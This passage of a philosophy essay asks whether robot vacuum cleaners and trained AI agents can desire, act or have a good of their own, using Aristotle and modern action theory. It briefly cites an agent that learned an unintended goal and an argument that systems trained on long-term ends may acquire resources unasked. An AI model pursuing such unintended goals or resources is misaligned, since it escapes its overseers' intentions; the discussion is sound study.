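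Butlin applies all the conditions except consciousness to several AI systems. The simple network's reward does not qualify it, because the reward arrives after the network has finished processing. In *algorithm distillation*, a network receives a record of earlier observations, actions and rewards as its input, so it can connect a reward with what led to it and change how it acts. The Go-playing program AlphaGo has a *value network* that evaluates positions it might reach, and these evaluations affect which moves it makes. It does this while playing, without reward or learning, so Butlin concludes that a system can be a candidate even if it is no longer being trained. He is more doubtful about a *deep Q-network*, which calculates a value for each available action. Those values come at the end of the evaluation, and he thinks they are more like feeling motivated to do something than like finding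 it pleasant.

Butlin also considers an objection close to Jonas's view, that only living things that maintain themselves have the interests such states require. He replies that animals have pleasant and unpleasant experiences connected with reproduction, which does nothing to keep the individual animal alive. He adds that a non-living system could copy the internal processes behind these experiences, and that conscious experience depends on what goes on inside. Jonas would reject this last claim, because he thought that only a being whose existence is at risk can feel, and that a copy of the processes would leave out the risk.

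The vacuum cleaner seems to meet the first two conditions. Its low-battery signal picks out a current state, and the robot responds by getting out of that state, which looks like avoidance. If we set consciousness aside, it fails only the third condition, because the signal triggers the trip to the dock directly. An engineer could change that by having the program weigh the battery level against the remaining dirt before deciding what to do. It would be strange if so small a change gave a vacuum cleaner the makings of displeasure. Butlin says that the conditions on what such a state must bring about need a fuller account, and this example suggests that "further cognition" must mean considerably more than comparing two numbers.

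## Judging whether its movement is action

A thirsty woman walking to the tap may shiver, hiccup and trip over the rug. She wants water the whole time, but only the walking is something she does to get it. So someone who grants that a machine has desires must still ask which of its movements, if any, are its actions. Aristotle has two standards for this, and people arguing about machines can easily switch between them without noticing.

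### Voluntary movement and choice

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, III.1, Aristotle defines an act as voluntary when its moving principle is in the agent and the agent knows the particular circumstances. Force can prevent an act from being voluntary, as when a wind carries a man off and he contributes nothing. Ignorance can too, as when someone fires a catapult when he only meant to show how it works.

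Acts done from appetite or anger still count as voluntary. Otherwise, Aristotle argues, neither children nor other animals would act voluntarily. He also thinks it absurd to say that pleasant things force us from outside, since people do everything for the sake of something pleasant or noble. The dog therefore drinks voluntarily, even though seeing the water set it moving.

*Choice* (*prohairesis*) is desire shaped by deliberation about how to reach an end. *Action in the strict sense* (*praxis*) is what a being does from choice, so dogs and toddlers never act in this sense. The philosopher Paul Carron notes that Aristotle considers the voluntary broader than choice and says that children and animals share in it. On Carron's reading, we can still appropriately praise or blame them for what they cause through their own conscious activity.

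A critic who says that a robot doesn't act because it never reflects on what to do is using the higher standard, which the dog also fails. Even the lower standard is demanding. If someone carries the vacuum cleaner into the kitchen, it is like the man in the wind. If it drives there, the moving principle is inside it in at least one sense, because its motor and program are on board. But whether it is aware of the circumstances is the earlier question about perception.

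Mistakes are harder still to classify. Suppose the vacuum cleaner misclassifies an earring as a crumb and sucks it up. Aristotle calls an act done through ignorance involuntary only if the agent is pained by it and regrets it. Otherwise, he calls it merely "not voluntary". Regret helps people avoid repeating mistakes, and the robot could likewise store the error and avoid earrings in future, but that would not show that the mistake had pained it.

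### What a part does and what the whole does

In the last chapter of *On the Motion of Animals*, Aristotle gives the pounding heart as an example of a movement that needs no desire. He calls it involuntary, in a different sense from the one in the *Ethics*, and calls sleep, waking and breathing non-voluntary. He suggests that the heart moves so conspicuously because it is "in a sense a separate vital organism".

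In *Aristotle on Animal Self-Motion*, Coren (2019) gives the example of a rabbit that sees a fox running towards it. The rabbit becomes afraid without intending to, and its heart beats faster, which helps it run. The running is voluntary and the faster heartbeat is not, though both are part of the same escape.

A robot's movements divide in a similar way. As the vacuum cleaner's processor warms up, its cooling fan spins faster, which keeps the machine going much as breathing keeps the rabbit going. An engineer can tell such movements from those that belong to the whole machine by changing the target and seeing what else changes. Sending the vacuum cleaner to the bedroom instead of the dock changes its steering, but the fan still responds only to heat.

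Tyler Burge uses a similar distinction to explain what he calls primitive agency. He requires "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism" (quoted in Wong, *Interrogating artificial agency*) that comes from the organism's central capacities and not purely from its sub-systems. Burge thinks even certain single-celled organisms meet this requirement. On his view, a creature can therefore act without perceiving, as long as it coordinates itself as a whole. Aristotle would not call this self-movement, because he thinks self-movement has to start from cognition.

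The vacuum cleaner also has central coordination, since one program directs its wheels and brushes. If coordination were enough, it would be a primitive agent. But Burge is describing organisms, and by "functioning" he may mean more than coordination, because an organism's functions serve its own life. Anyone who denies that the vacuum cleaner is a primitive agent will have to argue that it lacks functions of this kind.

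### Davidson on causes and Frankfurt on guidance

The modern philosophy of action developed in the twentieth century, and its leading figures have often claimed Aristotle as a predecessor. Alanen (2022), in *Aristotle on Action and Agency*, observes that Donald Davidson and Elizabeth Anscombe both drew on him but held very different views, and warns against assuming that he was asking the same questions as they were. Davidson's and Anscombe's criteria for action are still worth applying to the vacuum cleaner, because each identifies something different that it might lack.

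Davidson held that we act for a reason when a desire, together with a belief about how to satisfy it, causes what we do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut. He may also want a cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but on Davidson's view the desire for a haircut is the one that caused it.

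This part of the test is easier to run on a machine than on Larry. Some docks both charge a vacuum cleaner and empty its dustbin, so either a low battery or a full bin would make sense of a trip to the dock, and an engineer can look up which one triggered it. Davidson's criterion presupposes beliefs and desires, so it does not settle whether a low-battery signal is a desire or a stored location is a belief.

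Davidson also saw that a desire and a belief can cause the movement they give a reason for without making it an intentional action. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would do it. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his hands loosen, but he does not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*.

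Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner's battery runs low at the top of a ramp, and the falling voltage releases its brake, so that it rolls down into its dock. The low battery caused the robot to return to its dock, but the robot did not drive there.

A causal chain can also go wrong between the agent's movement and its result. In another of Davidson's cases, a man shoots at his enemy and misses by a mile, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. One repair is to count the result as intentional only if it came about roughly as the agent planned. If a robot stores its planned route, we can compare the plan with what happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of the repairs philosophers have proposed for deviant chains has won general agreement.

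Harry Frankfurt thought that whether a movement is an action depends on whether the agent guides it while it is happening, not on what came before it. The climber wasn't guiding his hands, because they would have loosened in the same way even if the rope had been stickier. In Frankfurt's best-known example, a spider walking along the ground guides its own legs. If a boy ties strings to the legs and moves them in the same pattern, the spider isn't walking.

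Guidance is a sensible way to sort the robot's movements. When a child steers the vacuum cleaner by remote control, the child guides it. When it drives itself to its dock over a slippery rug, its program guides it by correcting each skid. When it rolls down the ramp, nothing in it guides the movement, because nothing in it would have steered or braked if the dock had been a little to the left.

But guidance must be more than correction during the movement, because a person's pupils keep adjusting to the light without the person doing it. The guidance has to come from the agent, and we take for granted that a spider or a dog is one. Wong separates the question of whether a system's behaviour exercises its agency from the question of whether the system is an agent at all. Philosophers of action have mostly worked on the first, since they were thinking about healthy adult humans. Frankfurt's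 criterion shows which of the vacuum cleaner's movements would be its actions *if* it is an agent.

### Anscombe's question

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) begins from the question "Why?". *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks 2004) distinguishes three uses of the question. If I say that the cafeteria is serving chips, someone who asks "Why?" may want my evidence. If the lights go out, they want to know the cause, such as a blown fuse. If a man suddenly walks out of a lecture, they want to know his reason, which may be that he needed more coffee. For Anscombe, an action is intentional when the question applies in this last sense.

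Her main example is a man moving his arm up and down. Asked why, he says he is working a pump. If we keep asking why, he says he is pumping water into a house, and then that the water is poisoned and he means to kill the people inside. Each answer gives the end that the previous one served. If he replied "I wasn't aware I was doing that" at some point, the question would no longer apply, because he was not doing that thing intentionally.

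Someone who is acting must also know what he is doing without observing it. A patient who watches in a mirror as a machine moves her arm in circles knows that her arm is moving, but she isn't moving it. A man writing on a board doesn't need to read the board to know what he is writing.

The vacuum cleaner's log might contain the entry "returning to dock: battery low". This answers "Why?" when the question is about a cause. An engineer could fit a cistern with a display that shows "filling: water low", but nobody would think this was the cistern's reason for filling.

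A more interesting likeness is in how the robot handles errors. The program corrects the map if it shows a wall where there is none, but if the robot drifts off its planned path, the program corrects the movement and keeps the path. Anscombe took from Aristotle the remark that in cases like the second, "the mistake is in the performance". The stored path sets a standard for what the robot does instead of reporting it, which is part of what she meant by practical knowledge. But she also meant that the agent understands what it is doing under a description such as "docking", and the path doesn't provide that understanding, since a path on a grid contains nothing about docking or why one would want to dock.

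Her criterion also has trouble with some human cases. Someone pressing hard to make ten carbon copies at once may not know whether he is making ten until he checks, yet if it works he has made them intentionally. A dizzy person may know without observation that she is falling and that dizziness is the cause, though she isn't falling intentionally. Speaks suspects that we know what we are doing without observation *because* we are acting intentionally, in which case this knowledge can't be what makes the action intentional.

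A dog can't answer the question. If Anscombe's criterion requires the ability to answer, it belongs with Aristotle's higher standard, and a machine that fails it might still move voluntarily.

### Dretske's bird and Butlin's objection

Fred Dretske's account suits machines better, because it does not mention language or reflection. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out its conditions for an output to be an action:

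- The system has an internal state that is correlated with some feature of its surroundings.
- The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
- It learns this partly *because* the state is correlated with that feature.

Dretske thought that in action, a thought causes movement because of what the thought is about. For example, when a bird learns to eat red pellets, its visual system enters a particular state whenever the pellets are in view. Pecking in that state brings palatable food, so the bird forms a connection between the state and pecking. The connection exists because the state indicates red pellets, so what the state indicates now helps explain why the bird pecks.

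A thermostat has a state that correlates with low temperatures and switches the boiler on, but a designer made that connection. Dretske requires the connection to come from learning, so by his standard a vacuum cleaner with a fixed program does not act, however well it navigates. Dennett asked why it should matter whether learning, evolution or a designer made the connection, and Butlin admits that a full answer would take more work. But without the requirement, thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant Dretske discusses whose flowers change colour at the height of summer.

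Dretske argued in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible because nothing artificial could be a product of learning. That premise looks plainly false now that engineers train so much of what they build.

Butlin himself objects that the conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. For each training picture in turn, its trainers compared its answer with the correct label and adjusted its connections. It developed something like a "panda" pattern, which came to produce the answer "panda" because it occurred with pictures of pandas. AlexNet meets all three conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. It has a function, but that isn't enough to make it an agent, since a heart has a function too and isn't an agent.

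Butlin argues that AlexNet lacks any use for the *effects* of its answers, since calling one picture a panda makes no difference to which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, what the system does affects what it meets afterwards, and it can learn to favour a move because of what the move leads to, as the robot in the hall did with the step from A to B. Butlin calls behaviour *instrumental* when a system produces an output for the sake of what it leads to. He says that a system is an agent if it satisfies Dretske's conditions and has also learned to behave instrumentally.

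The robot in the hall has minimal agency of this kind with only two stored numbers. This is a real difference from AlexNet, and it explains why researchers call only the robot an "agent". But Butlin attributes goals on the basis of learning history, without asking whether anything appears to the robot or is good for it. A follower of Aristotle can therefore accept all of this and still deny that the robot moves itself.

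### Searching two steps ahead

Butlin (2023) claims in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that we may reasonably say a system acts for reasons if it uses a model of its surroundings to look ahead.

For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might reach a junction. If it turns left into the lounge, it collects dirt worth 3 points straight away, and its best next move there earns 1 more. If it turns right into a corridor, it earns nothing at first, but its next move takes it to the dock, which is worth 6 points because the battery is low. Points from the second move count for 0.9 of their value.

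- Left: 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9
- Right: 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4

The robot turns right, although left offers more at once.

Now suppose there is a door in front of the dock, and the robot's model includes a probability *p* that the door is open. Bumping into the closed door costs 1 point. Turning right is then worth

0.9 × [6*p* − (1 − *p*)] = 0.9 × (7*p* − 1).

If the door is open 80% of the time, this comes to 4.14, and the robot still turns right. It turns left once *p* falls below about 0.76. Changing one fact in the model changes what the robot does, in the direction the fact supports, without retraining the robot or having it bump into the door first.

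Butlin has this in mind when he says, according to Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency*, that such systems act on "facts which count in favour of their actions, given their goals". A robot with only a stored score for each turn might make all the same turns, but nothing in it would correspond to the fact that the corridor leads to the dock.

Dung replies that this is only goal-directed control, which is what the spoiled-food test measures. On his account, acting for reasons also requires beliefs that belong to the system as a whole, and it may also require the ability to consider one's reasons *as* reasons and endorse or reject them. He proposes that beliefs and reflection are enough for intentional agency, but leaves open whether less would be enough. If reflection is necessary, few animals act for reasons, so a robot's inability to reflect would not make it less of an agent than a dog.

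*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that the essential property of any agent is its ability to model what would happen if it did one thing or another. The robot at the junction qualifies as an agent on this account. The robot in the hall seems not to, because it has its two numbers but no model, although it passes Butlin's test for minimal agency.

Searching ahead also resembles Aristotle's deliberation, in which a person who needs a coat works back to something he can do now. Aristotle treats choice, the higher standard, as a kind of desire, so the robot can't meet it without meeting the lower one. On his view the robot has the calculating part of choice, and whether it has choice depends on whether it wants to reach the dock.

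Human planning also involves commitment, which a search can lack. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that an intention settles what to do. Once I have decided on Daytona Beach over Poughkeepsie for my holiday, I stop deliberating and book a hotel, even if I think the two are equally good. A robot halfway between two equally good docks might turn back and forth until its battery died if it repeated its search at every step. An engineer can prevent this by making the robot keep to a plan unless something important changes. The robot would then have a state that functions in some ways like an intention.

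It takes experiments to find out whether a trained network searches ahead at all. Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, is a good test because the player can't pull a box, so one careless push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues reported evidence of planning inside a network trained on this game. Skilful play alone would be weak evidence, because a network might have learned many patterns that usually work. The stronger test, as with the blind agents' floor plans, is to alter the plan and see whether the moves change to match.

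### Behaviour, architecture and degrees

Here are the verdicts on a dog and two robots.

| Criterion | Dog going to its bowl | Vacuum cleaner with a fixed program | Robot that learned from reward and searches ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson: a desire and a belief cause the movement in the right way | Acts, if it wants the water and believes it is there | Acts only if its battery signal and map count as desire and belief | Acts only if its values and model count as desire and belief |
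| Frankfurt: the agent guides the movement | Acts | Its program guides it; acts if it is an agent | The same |
| Anscombe: "Why?" asks for the agent's reason | Cannot answer | Can display a cause | Can display the fact that decided the search, with no sign of understanding it |
| Dretske: what a state has come to indicate through learning explains the movement | Acts, if it learned where the bowl is | Does not act | Acts |
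| Butlin: learned instrumental behaviour | Acts, if it learned how to get water | Does not act | Acts |

Each row requires different evidence. Wong sorts approaches to agency by whether they are based on a system's behaviour or its *architecture*, meaning how it works inside. A behavioural approach means watching a system as a field biologist would watch a new species. Its weakness is that people see agency too readily. In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, viewers attributed agency to moving geometric shapes. An architectural approach starts from clear cases of agents, usually humans, and involves looking for the same machinery elsewhere, so it may reject a system merely because it is built differently.

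Wong concludes that we need to consider both how a machine behaves and what is inside it. If a machine behaved exactly like an agent and we then discovered that nothing inside it could plausibly support that behaviour, he thinks we would stop regarding it as an agent. To take a small example, an observer who saw the vacuum cleaner arrive in its dock, but not the ramp's role, would credit it with driving skilfully.

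Dung scores a system on five dimensions instead of giving a single verdict. The vacuum cleaner with the fixed program does well on *efficacy*, because it acts on the physical world without anyone's help. It has some *goal-directedness*, since it heads for its dock from many places and around obstacles, and some *autonomy*, since it starts without a command. To score high on autonomy, it would have to rely more on what it has learned than on what its designers built in. It scores nothing on *planning*, despite its route-finder, because Dung counts only a learned sensitivity to what leads to what. It also has no *intentionality*, by which Dung means the ability to act for reasons.

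A profile like this is more informative than "yes" or "no", and it can show that a machine exceeds an animal in one respect and falls short in another. But Dung follows Dennett in holding that, at the lowest level, a system has a goal if talk of goals helps us predict or explain its behaviour. Anyone who doubts that the vacuum cleaner wants anything will also doubt its score for goal-directedness.

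### Whether the programmer is the real mover

A common objection is that the vacuum cleaner drives to its dock because a programmer wrote instructions for it to do so. On this view, the programmer moves the machine as a walker moves a stick, and asking whether the machine acts makes no more sense than asking whether the stick does.

Aristotle considered a similar worry about animals. In *Physics* VIII.2, as Coren explains, he notes that an animal can be still and then start to move, though nothing outside appears to push it. If motion can begin from nothing in an animal, it might also begin from nothing in the universe, which would challenge Aristotle's belief that there had always been motion. He answered that the animal's motion does not begin from nothing.

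In *Physics* VIII.6, Aristotle says that the cause of the animal's movement "is not derived from the animal itself". The surrounding air and many other things enter the animal and cause changes in it. After a meal, for example, it sleeps while it digests, then wakes and moves when the food has spread through its body. The first principle of that movement came from outside. Coren argues that Aristotle still regards the animal as moving itself, because self-movement is compatible with this dependence on outside things.

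Outside causes of a robot's movement, even decisive ones, do not show that something else is moving it. A dog's behaviour also depends on its breeder, its trainer and its food. Comparing the robot to a stick is also a poor choice, because a stick stops when the walker lets go, whereas a robot vacuum cleaner keeps finding its way round new obstacles after its programmer has changed jobs or died. The programmer is more like the builder whose craft, Aristotle says, is the cause of a house. The programmer's craft explains why the vacuum cleaner exists and how it works, but the programmer did not decide on a particular detour round a laundry basket.

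The objection is correct about remote control, where somebody decides on each turn. It also has some force when nobody is steering. The air and food in Aristotle's example affect the dog through its own body and desires, and have no purpose in doing so. A programmer, by contrast, supplies the robot's target, which takes the place of desire, and does so to serve people who want clean floors.

Learning weakens this objection but does not remove it. A robot trained by reward works out for itself how to reach the dock, and it may end up with a target that nobody intended, as the agent that ran past the coin seems to have done. But an engineer still chose the reward. A defender of the robot can point again to the sheepdog, which has desires of its own although shepherds bred it for their purposes. This reply works for dogs because things can go well or badly for the dog itself, whatever the shepherds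 intended. The objection therefore depends on whether things can also go well or badly for a robot.

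## Judging whether an artefact can have a good of its own

A *good of its own* is what benefits a thing itself, as opposed to its makers or users. A dog seems to have one, because chocolate is bad for it and would be just as bad for a stray that nobody owned. Long hair is bad for a vacuum cleaner in a different way. It winds round the brushes and strains the motor, but only the owner loses anything when the motor fails.

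According to step 2 of the argument from Aristotle, only a being with a good of its own, for which things can be good or bad, can have desires. If no artefact could be such a being, no machine could desire anything, and the impossibility claim is true at least of desire. If some artefact could be such a being, a critic of existing machines can establish at most the absence claim.

### The bed that sprouts

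In *Physics* II.1, Aristotle says that natural things, such as animals, plants, earth and fire, each have an internal source of movement and rest. "Movement" here includes growing, shrinking and changing in quality. A bed, considered as a bed, has no such source, though the material it is made of does. In the same way, a vacuum cleaner that falls downstairs does so because it is heavy, not because it is a vacuum cleaner.

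A vacuum cleaner that drives to its dock seems to be an exception, since its motor and program are inside it, but Aristotle also requires that the source of change belong to the thing because of what it is. A doctor who cures himself has the source of his recovery inside him, but only because the doctor and the patient happen to be the same man. Aristotle thinks that artefacts which can change themselves do so in this incidental way. The comparison fits the robot rather badly, because a patient doesn't have to be a doctor, but driving itself is part of what makes a machine a robot vacuum cleaner.

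Aristotle's claim that no artefact contains the source of its own production is harder to answer. Antiphon, an earlier thinker, had remarked that if you planted a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, you would get wood and not another bed. This suggests that a thing's real nature is its material. Aristotle replies that a man does come from a man, so living things pass on their form, and he concludes that a thing's nature is its form more than its material.

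A living thing's form also sets the end of its growth. Aristotle uses "end" to mean what is best, not merely what comes last, and he mocks a poet for calling death the end for which a man was born. The user, however, sets the standard for an artefact. A helmsman, for example, knows what shape a helm should have and tells the maker.

### The argument that a machine's ends are someone else's

These remarks suggest an argument against machines:

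1. An artefact's ends come from the people who make and use it.
2. A thing has a good of its own only if it has ends of its own.
3. So no artefact has a good of its own.

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, treats an advanced AI system as a complex artefact whose ends people impose on it through design, training and deployment. On this account, an oak feeds, grows and reproduces by nature, but maximising a reward is no more natural to silicon than being a bed is to wood. George (2025), in *An Aristotelian-Thomistic Discussion of the Definition of Life*, goes further and denies that artificial things have any tendencies of their own. A torch shines only because someone has put together chemicals that tend to produce electricity and a filament that tends to glow. She thinks the same is true of AI and concludes that it cannot be alive.

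Bred animals are a difficulty for the argument. Breeders shape cattle to produce meat. The New Atlantis' *AI Will Seem to Be Alive* quotes the theologian Jean Porter, who sees something perverse in cattle with so much muscle that they cannot walk. Her complaint makes sense only if the cattle have a good that differs from the breeder's. A defender of the argument can fairly answer that breeders only modify what cattle inherit from other cattle. The argument would then apply only to things people make from scratch.

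Suppose chemists assemble a bacterium from bottled ingredients that matches a natural one molecule for molecule. It takes in sugar, repairs its membrane and divides. Poison seems as bad for it as for the natural one, even if the chemists want it only for making insulin. Its daughters come from a bacterium just as a man comes from a man, and it would be strange if they had a good of their own when their parent had none.

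The defender could say that the chemists did not make an artefact. They brought materials together, as a gardener does with seed and soil, and a natural thing resulted. This rescues the argument only by changing what "artefact" means, so that coming from a factory would no longer show that a machine is an artefact. Thomas Aquinas, whom George follows, should have some sympathy with this. In a passage that The New Atlantis quotes, he describes nature as God's art, as if a shipbuilder could give timbers the power to form themselves into a ship. For Aquinas, then, even an oak has a maker, and it is natural because it pursues its end from within.

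In *Examining Aristotle's Substance*, Braden Cooper proposes a spectrum between artefacts and natural substances, with AI systems moving along it as they develop. He draws on xenobots, tiny robots that researchers built from frog cells and that can reproduce, and classifies them as AI. Xenobots do blur the line, but they are poor evidence about AI because the frog cells were already alive. For other AI systems, he relies mainly on their ability to act without human input. A wind-up toy can do that too once wound, and Cooper himself denies that the toy's motion is its own.

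The agent that learned to run past the coin to the end of the level is a more direct challenge to the first premise, because nobody gave it that target. Fourie offers two explanations of unintended goals. One is what Aristotle calls *hypothetical necessity*. If there is to be a house, for example, there must be bricks and beams. Similarly, if people train a system to pursue long-term ends where resources are scarce, it may have to acquire resources, whether or not anyone asked it to. The other is accident, as when a man goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Accident explains the coin agent better, since the coin happened to be at the right-hand end of every training level.

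The first premise is therefore false as it stands, but this does not mean that the agent has a good of its own. A goal that is not the maker's may not belong to the agent either. Reaching the end of the level did not benefit the trainers, and nothing suggests that it benefited the agent.

It also matters little whether a machine can choose its ends. A dog can't decide to stop wanting food, yet things go well or badly for it. Cooper discusses what the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig calls the finality argument, according to which an AI can never be fully autonomous because it would have no basis for changing the final goal its creator gave it. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that the AI has no good of its own.

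George makes a better argument in a footnote. She says that even an artefact that produced new parts of itself would not strictly move itself, because it is a collection of substances and not a single substance, so there is no "it". If she is right, there is no single thing for a good to belong to. But a dog also consists of countless molecules, and we need to explain what makes it one thing besides the fact that it is natural. Perhaps its matter is special, or perhaps its parts belong together because they maintain one another.

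### Whether the matter has to be alive

Functionalists define a mental state by its role, whatever fills that role. Magee (2008) explains in *Aristotle and Contemporary Theories of Mind* that, on this view, a computer is in pain according to a psychological theory if its behaviour and internal states are related in the way that pain involves under that theory.

In the 1970s Hilary Putnam, one of the founders of functionalism, and Martha Nussbaum read Aristotle as holding something close to this view. Cohen (1992), in *Hylomorphism and Functionalism*, sets out the evidence. Hylomorphism is Aristotle's view that soul is to body as form is to matter. Aristotle says that a scientist will define anger by its matter, as the boiling of blood around the heart, and a philosopher by its form, as a desire for retaliation. He also thinks that animals without flesh feel touch through some other part that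 does the same job. He adds that even if every circle anyone had ever seen were bronze, bronze would still be no part of what a circle is. He may have thought that flesh is likewise no part of what a human being is, though the text is unclear.

Burnyeat (1992), in *Is an Aristotelian Philosophy of Mind Still Credible?*, replies that no modern functionalist could accept Aristotle's conception of matter. Functionalists appeal to the organisation of matter to explain how it can have a mind, a problem that comes from Descartes, who held that matter is by nature mindless. On Burnyeat's reading, Aristotle never has this problem, because an animal consists of matter that is essentially alive and capable of awareness. He cites Aristotle's principle that a dead eye is an eye in name only, like an eye carved in stone. If flesh must be alive to be flesh, nobody can start with lifeless flesh and add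 the right organisation.

Cohen answers that Aristotle applies the same principle to tools and metals. A wooden saw is a saw in name only, because it cannot cut, and even copper and silver are what they are because of what they can do. So the principle is about function and doesn't show that animals contain a special living stuff. But a defender of the functionalist reading still has to say what persists when a dog dies. According to a reviewer in Bryn Mawr Classical Review, Jennifer Whiting answers that "flesh" can mean either living tissue or the mixture of elements that composes it. On her view, eighty-five pounds of earth, air, fire and water can happen to be a German shepherd. The reviewer objects that this makes being a dog look like an accidental property of the mixture, whereas for Aristotle the dog is more basic than the mixture.

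Cohen thinks that the functionalist reading survives Burnyeat's attack, but he points out that Aristotle often writes as if the soul makes things happen, and it is hard to see how a mere organisation could do that. Perhaps Aristotle was speaking loosely, as we do when we say that a program "tells" a computer what to do, but Cohen is not convinced that this explains all such passages.

Putnam and Nussbaum had meanwhile changed their minds. According to the same review, their reply to Burnyeat defended Aristotle because he was not a standard functionalist. Putnam still believed that we are physical beings, according to OUPblog, but he denied that physics, chemistry and neuroscience could give a complete account of us.

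On the earlier Putnam-Nussbaum reading, a machine of metal and silicon could in principle have a soul in Aristotle's sense, but existing robots may not qualify. The soul's powers include taking nourishment, perceiving and moving, so a machine that copied only a dog's route-finding would have copied only a small part of the dog's organisation.

On Burnyeat's reading of Aristotle, no arrangement of lifeless parts can perceive or want anything. This rules out the vacuum cleaner, but not the synthetic bacterium if its matter is alive. Anyone who bases the impossibility claim on this reading must also defend the theory of matter it attributes to Aristotle. Burnyeat himself thought that theory was beyond belief and that we could only junk Aristotle's philosophy of mind.

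*Aristotelian materialism* (2006) attributes a middle position to Aristotle, arguing that he was a functionalist of a kind but held that only the appropriate sort of matter can realise a human mind. *The thoroughly modern Aristotle* similarly argues that he rejected the idea of moving a mind to a new body by copying its organisation. The wooden saw suggests why a functionalist might agree that matter is important. Cutting requires something hard, and feeling hunger may likewise require something that only certain chemistry can do. If so, we would need to know what that is before ruling silicon out.

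### Membership of a life-form

If neither a thing's origin nor its material settles whether it has a good of its own, we need to know where such a good comes from. The philosopher Michael Thompson (*Life and Action*, 2008) starts from sentences like "the dog has four legs". This sentence describes how dogs are without claiming that every dog has four legs, so a three-legged dog does not refute it. Judged by that description, the three-legged dog lacks something. On this approach, how well an individual is doing depends on how its kind of creature lives. Porter similarly says that we can tell a scrawny puppy from a robust one, or a dying ficus from a happy one, and that it would be absurd to call these judgements arbitrary.

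The manual for a vacuum cleaner may contain a sentence with the same grammar, such as "this model returns to its dock when the battery is low". By that standard, a unit that stays under the bed when its battery is low is defective. But the manufacturer chose the standard and could have chosen another, whereas no manufacturer decided how many legs dogs should have.

This account is hard to apply to machines because we must already know whether a thing is alive before we can treat such a sentence as a description of its life-form. Thompson would reply that the idea of life is basic. We understand the words in the usual lists of vital signs, such as "metabolism" and "reproduction", only because we already have some grasp of living things. This defence is reasonable for dogs and ficuses, and it also works for the synthetic bacterium, which shares its form with natural ones. But it gives us no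 way to decide whether a new kind of machine is alive, and no reason to rule one out.

### Self-production and self-maintenance

Some of Jonas's successors offer a more usable test. Like the organisational approach, it is based on how an organism's parts produce one another. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called a living cell *autopoietic*, or self-producing, because the reactions inside it make the membrane that holds their ingredients together. Varela's favourite example was a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The sugar is food only because the bacterium needs it to go on producing itself.

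Aristotle's account of nutrition contains part of this idea. Benjamin Koons (2025), in *Aristotle's Many Lives*, explains that for Aristotle nourishment preserves a living body, which exists only as long as it is nourished. Electricity, by contrast, drives a vacuum cleaner's wheels but never replaces a worn brush. George draws the same contrast between a plant and a streetlamp that turns itself on. Both respond to light, but only the plant uses the energy it takes in to make new parts.

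Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, argued in 2005 that self-production alone cannot explain how a living thing can be doing better or worse, because a cell either produces itself or does not. He added the requirement of *adaptivity*, which means that the organism registers when it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive and acts to counter the drift.

In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde built on such ideas in a definition of agency with three conditions:

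- *Individuality*: the system's own activity marks it off as a unit distinct from its surroundings.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system itself regulates its exchanges with its surroundings, at least some of the time.
- *Normativity*: it does so by norms that arise from its own activity, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

The vacuum cleaner does fairly well on the second condition, because it sets off by itself and steers. It fails the first because a factory made its casing and it would remain the same object if it never ran again. It also fails the third, the condition closest to having a good of its own. Missing the dock counts as a failure only because people want the machine charged and the floor clean.

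A candle flame is an awkward case for this approach. The flame's heat melts the wax that feeds it, and the flame lasts only while this continues, yet few people would say that a draught is bad for it. Koons considers a similar objection to Aristotle, that the only difference between feeding a fire and feeding an organism is that the organism is alive. He argues that, for Aristotle, we notice life first but the soul explains it, so we can define life by nutrition and nutrition by the soul without circularity. This may be sound as a theory of definition, but it would not help an engineer find out whether a machine had a soul.

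Di Paolo's concept of adaptivity gives a more practical reply. A hungry bacterium changes how it swims, whereas a flame does nothing when its wax runs low. A critic can still ask why continuing to exist should be *good* for the bacterium, rather than just something bacteria tend to do. The defender can answer that we can say what counts as failure for a bacterium without mentioning anybody else's purposes. That doesn't prove that the bacterium benefits, but it does distinguish it from the vacuum cleaner, whose failures we can define only by mentioning other people's purposes.

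### A history of selection or learning

Ruth Millikan, a philosopher of biology and language, explains a thing's function by its history. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function because earlier hearts helped animals to survive and reproduce by pumping, not by making noise. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has that function, so we can say that something is wrong with it. Millikan published this account in 1984, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, and extended it to what animals learn.

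This kind of account could include trained machines. The robot in the hall has its two stored values because of what its earlier moves led to. If such a history is enough to give something a function, the values have one, even though the robot is not alive and no engineer chose them.

A function need not benefit the thing that has it. A honeybee's sting protects the hive, but a bee that stings a person usually dies. Natural selection explains what the sting is for, but that doesn't make stinging good for the bee. Likewise, training strengthens a connection in a robot because the connection raised a score, and the score may measure only what the engineer wanted.

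A defender of the historical account could reply that we should count only histories in which a feature lasted because it benefited its bearer. For example, a dog keeps visiting the kitchen because it has found food there, and the food was good for it. But this reply relies on a separate account of what benefits a dog. Selection and learning can explain how the dog came to pursue what is good for it, but they do not seem to be what makes those things good for the dog.

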